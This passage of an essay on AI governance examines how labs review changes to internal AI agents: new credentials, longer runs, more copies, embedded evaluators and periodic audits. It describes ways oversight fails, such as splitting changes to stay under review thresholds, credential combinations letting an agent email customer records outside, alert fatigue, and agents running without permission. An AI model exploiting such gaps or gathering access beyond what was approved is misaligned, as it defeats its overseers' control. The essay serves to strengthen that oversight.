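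The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would apply when a training environment gains a new tool, but not when an agent that staff use at work gains a new credential. OpenAI later partly closed this gap. The Insider reports that by November, every job in OpenAI's research infrastructure in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

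Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Zvi would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the argument, but the usefulness of that access will depend on who the auditors are and what they may publish.

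By December 2026 OpenAI had also proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But a new credential or a longer run doesn't change a model's perplexity, so such thresholds could supplement checks on changes in use but not replace them. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

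### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could look for changes that nobody reported. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who only read Anthropic's description of the system might have missed them.

Companies have begun to make longer arrangements with outside assessors. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a deal that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, tools and systems. OpenAI ran a pilot with people from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors on October 9, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach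 of trust’*.

These evaluators still depend on the company. Anthropic told staff not to share some categories of information with METR, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot's findings. Withholding architectures could matter a great deal, because a new one might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Three safety researchers raised that concern inside OpenAI before it fired them. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and not for speaking out. Whoever is right, such a dispute may make employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, so contracts should state clearly what staff may tell them.

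The table compares the proposals on the five changes listed in the review procedure. Its entries for embedded evaluators apply to contracts that give them the relevant records.

| Change | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's training guidelines | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New user group** | If it raises insider risk | Staff only | No | Yes |
| **New credential** | If it invalidates the safety case | If it allows a new privileged task | During training only | Yes |
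| **Longer run limit** | If it invalidates the safety case | Probably | During training only | Yes |
| **Memory switched on** | If it invalidates the safety case | If the company calls it significant | During training only | Yes |
| **Tenfold rise in copies** | If it invalidates the safety case | Partly, through computing share | During training only | Yes |
| **Who could verify it** | Regulators, mostly from company evidence | Regulators and trusted outsiders | Senior staff, oversight committees and auditors | The evaluators, within the limits of their contract |

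The reporting proposals let the company decide when a change is significant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. Writing a shared list of changes that count as significant would be a useful early task for that body, because regulators could then check whether a company had followed the list instead of arguing about what "significant" means.

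### Ways the procedure can fail

A company can stay below a review threshold by splitting a large change into smaller ones. If reviewers compare the number of copies only with the previous week's, three weekly ninefold increases multiply it by 729 without reaching the tenfold trigger. Growth of 10% a week also avoids the trigger, even though the total increase passes tenfold in 25 weeks. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing every change with the last baseline they approved. The second ninefold increase would then trigger a review, because it would bring the number of copies to 81 times the baseline.

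The risk from permissions is harder to add up because it often comes from a combination. The agent in the earlier example, which gains one credential a week, has 26 after six months, or 325 possible pairs. One credential might let it read customer records and another let it send email. Each is harmless enough alone, but together they could let the agent email those records to outsiders. Reviewers should look at everything the agent can now reach, and each credential should expire unless somebody renews it, because staff who have moved on to another project may forget to remove it.

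Some actions can't be undone. The company can revoke a credential, but it can't recall a leaked file or a method that others have already copied, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. A person should approve each such action beforehand, at every stage of expansion.

Developers can undo a model's effect on other models, but they need to prepare for it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its training process to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers. Without records of those uses, a company could shut the model down and still train its successor on data or grades the model produced.

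Frequent alerts can wear reviewers out. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 daily runs, it produces about 300 false alarms a day. If it also flags one real event, an engineer who dismisses every alarm is right more than 99% of the time. The rule that pauses a run after an unanswered alert could make this worse, because a tired engineer may acknowledge alerts just to keep the run going. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce needless interruptions. Managers can add known bad cases to the alerts to check whether reviewers are still reading them.

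Restrictions also delay useful work. In August 2026 OpenAI said a significant number of its jobs remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed that work too. OpenAI accepts that its newer requirements slow releases. Delays are easier to justify for a credential that gives access to a training cluster than for one that gives access only to a lunch menu, so a company should approve routine changes in advance and have reviewers check the rest.

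More rules may not help if people want to get past them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, blames the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have layers of protection like those at nuclear plants and airports. Those layers also depend partly on procedure, but he is right that a hurried team can complete every form and learn nothing from it.

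### Checking changes and assessing the whole company

The alternative is to assess the whole company at regular intervals, as METR's 2026 pilot did with four developers. An assessor can then notice problems that no single change would reveal, such as staff who ignore alerts, credentials that slowly accumulate or an agent running without permission. Charnock and colleagues also consider a fixed schedule easier to enforce, since an official can see that a report is late without knowing anything about the company's systems.

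The weakness of scheduled assessments is delay. If they happen every 90 days, a change goes unassessed for 45 days on average, during which a system doing 30,000 runs a day completes 1.35 million runs. That delay is much too long for a new credential or a large increase in copies. Checks triggered by changes should take priority wherever serious harm could happen before the next scheduled assessment.

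Periodic assessment is still the best way to find out whether those checks work. The assessors can choose agents at random, compare what each can do now with its last approved baseline, and count the differences that nobody reviewed. If they examine 60 of a company's 2,000 agents and find no unreviewed credential, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 5%, so as many as 100 agents could still have one. If they find several in a sample that small, the company should stop adding copies and credentials until it knows how the changes got past review.
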